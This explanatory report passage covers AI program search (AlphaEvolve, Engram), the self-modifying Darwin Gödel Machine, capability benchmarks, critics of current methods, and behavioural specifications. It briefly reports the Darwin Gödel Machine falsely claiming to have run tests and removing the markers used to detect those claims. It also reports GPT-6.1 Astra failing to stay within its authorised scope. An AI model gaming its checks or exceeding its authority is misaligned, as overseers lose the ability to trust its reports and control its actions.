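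AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for computer programs. A language model proposes changes to a program, another program scores the results, and the best versions are changed further. One of its successes was a new way to multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. The schoolbook method for two-by-two grids takes eight multiplications, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it in seven. A four-by-four grid is a two-by-two grid of smaller grids, so applying his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method for complex numbers that takes 48. It also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

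People can read both results, check them and write them down for others to use. So search can produce a plan that people understand, not only something opaque like a file of weights. But AlphaEvolve needs a program that can score every candidate automatically. Matrix multiplication is easy to check, whereas nobody has a comparable test for general intelligence.

Search of this kind can also get stuck. *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization* (2026) tested OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, on the problem of sending data cheaply to several cloud providers. OpenEvolve kept making small changes to one family of shortcuts and stalled at a higher cost than the best human solution. Better solutions required turning the task into equations for a mathematical solver. This is the problem Clune described, in which the score rewards small steps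 in an unpromising direction. People got around it by designing Engram, a search system that tolerates temporary setbacks. Engram found solutions that used a solver, and did better on average even when OpenEvolve had a newer language model.

Another line of work lets a system modify itself. In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including Clune, built the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, tests each new version on coding tasks and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a test in several programming languages. It did worse when the researchers removed either the archive or the agent's ability to improve the part of itself that makes the changes.

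The agent redesigned its tools and working methods, but the language model that supplied most of its ability stayed the same throughout. In one run the researchers asked it to stop falsely claiming to have run tests. It got a perfect score by removing the markers they used to detect such claims, although they had told it not to.

### After "no trace"

Dehghani, who attributed the success of neural networks to computing power and size, wrote in 2017 that they had "no trace of AGI". That was defensible at the time, since each network did one kind of job and Google researchers didn't publish the transformer until three months later, but it doesn't describe the systems of 2026.

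METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by the time a skilled person needs. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts this at three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023. In May 2026 METR put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, the most METR's tasks can reliably measure. These are mostly software tasks, but progress in mathematics has been just as fast. The best model solved about 5% of FrontierMath's hardest problems in July 2025. The Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had solved 97.6% of a corrected set. The model also learned the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games.

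A single system that does all this is more than slightly general by the definition at the start of this report. Whether it is an AGI depends on how wide a range of tasks an AGI must handle, and several critics argue that this system's range is narrower than it looks.

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), Belova, Kansal and colleagues say that language models reason deeply only in fields such as mathematics and programming, which have exact notation and ways to check each step. They propose that people write similar abstractions for other fields, such as maps of how medical facts relate, and use them to generate exercises for small specialist models. Lenat and Marcus want to combine language models with a reasoner like Cyc. Both proposals bring back some of the hand-written knowledge that Sutton expected to lose out.

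Some recent evidence supports the critics. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues reported giving AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. OpenAI says it now has an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks. According to Help Net Security (September 2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took it four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Both findings fit the view that trained systems do best where answers can be checked automatically, although two research questions are a very small sample and a system that needs help may still be useful.

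Roitblat makes a stronger claim, that current models can't solve problems that require a new insight. His example is a chessboard with two opposite corners removed, which can't be covered with dominoes. You can prove this without trying every arrangement if you notice that each domino covers one square of each colour and the two missing squares are the same colour. He says models can reproduce such insights only when people have already published them. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. If even a few of the new results hold up, his claim is too strong, though OpenAI warns that those without computer-checked proofs could contain errors.

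*Optimisation Is Not What You Need* (2025) criticises the training itself. It argues that rewarding correct answers, however the system reaches them, needn't produce an agent that considers the possibilities or knows when to say "I do not know". The warning is fair, and the fractured representations in the skull networks illustrate it well. But it doesn't show that training can't produce such an agent, and developers can also reward admissions of ignorance.

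LeCun and Sutton also reject the current route. LeCun still maintained in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. Sutton has objected that these models learn mainly from what people wrote instead of from the results of their own actions. Neither recommends going back to writing the solution down.

### What people still write down

Roitblat lists 17 things that people contribute to a language model, from the number of layers to the wording of the prompt, and only one that the machine contributes, which is adjusting its parameters. The count is a little unfair, because that one item covers billions of numbers that nobody knows how to choose. But he is right that people make most of the decisions that can be put into words.

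| What people write or choose | What it settles | What it leaves to training |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Which calculations the network can make, and in what order | The weights |
| Objective | Which outputs count as better | How the network produces them |
| Data | Which facts and skills the network meets | Which of them it keeps, and in what form |
| Training environments | Which tasks and tools it practises with | The methods it picks up |
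| Graders | Which attempts earn a reward | Whether it does the task or merely satisfies the grader |
| Behavioural specification | How the developers want it to behave | Whether it does so in new situations |

The last row has become more important as models have taken on longer tasks. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out how a model should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, which mostly explains the company's reasons instead of listing rules. Both documents are much more detailed than an objective, and unlike Cyc's rules, they are written in ordinary language.

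Developers can't enter such a document into a network the way Cyc's staff entered a rule. One common method is to have a model write answers, have the same model or another one judge them against the document, and train on the results. The network learns from the examples and the judgements, which are only a sample of what the document covers. Networks that do equally well on that sample can still behave differently in other situations, as the 100 copies of BERT did. Anthropic says in the constitution that training is imperfect and that a Claude model could have mistaken views or harmful values.

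OpenAI ran into this problem in September 2026. According to Reuters, it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. The Model Spec had required models to act within an agreed scope since 2025, but training hadn't made the model do so reliably.

The specification was still useful, because OpenAI could test the model against it and hold back the release if it failed. But tests give limited assurance. Suppose testers run 1,000 independent tasks and the model never exceeds its authority. They can be 95% confident only that it would exceed its authority in fewer than about 0.3% of similar tasks. At a million tasks a day, that would still allow nearly 3,000 violations a day, even if users' tasks resembled the test tasks.

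This still involves design, because developers choose each ingredient for a reason and can predict some of the results. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, for example, it forecast how well the model would predict text, using smaller models that needed at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Designing a system through a training recipe gives the designer less control than a bridge engineer has. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's average error before training finished, but it had to run GPT-6.1 Astra to find out whether the model would stay within its authority.
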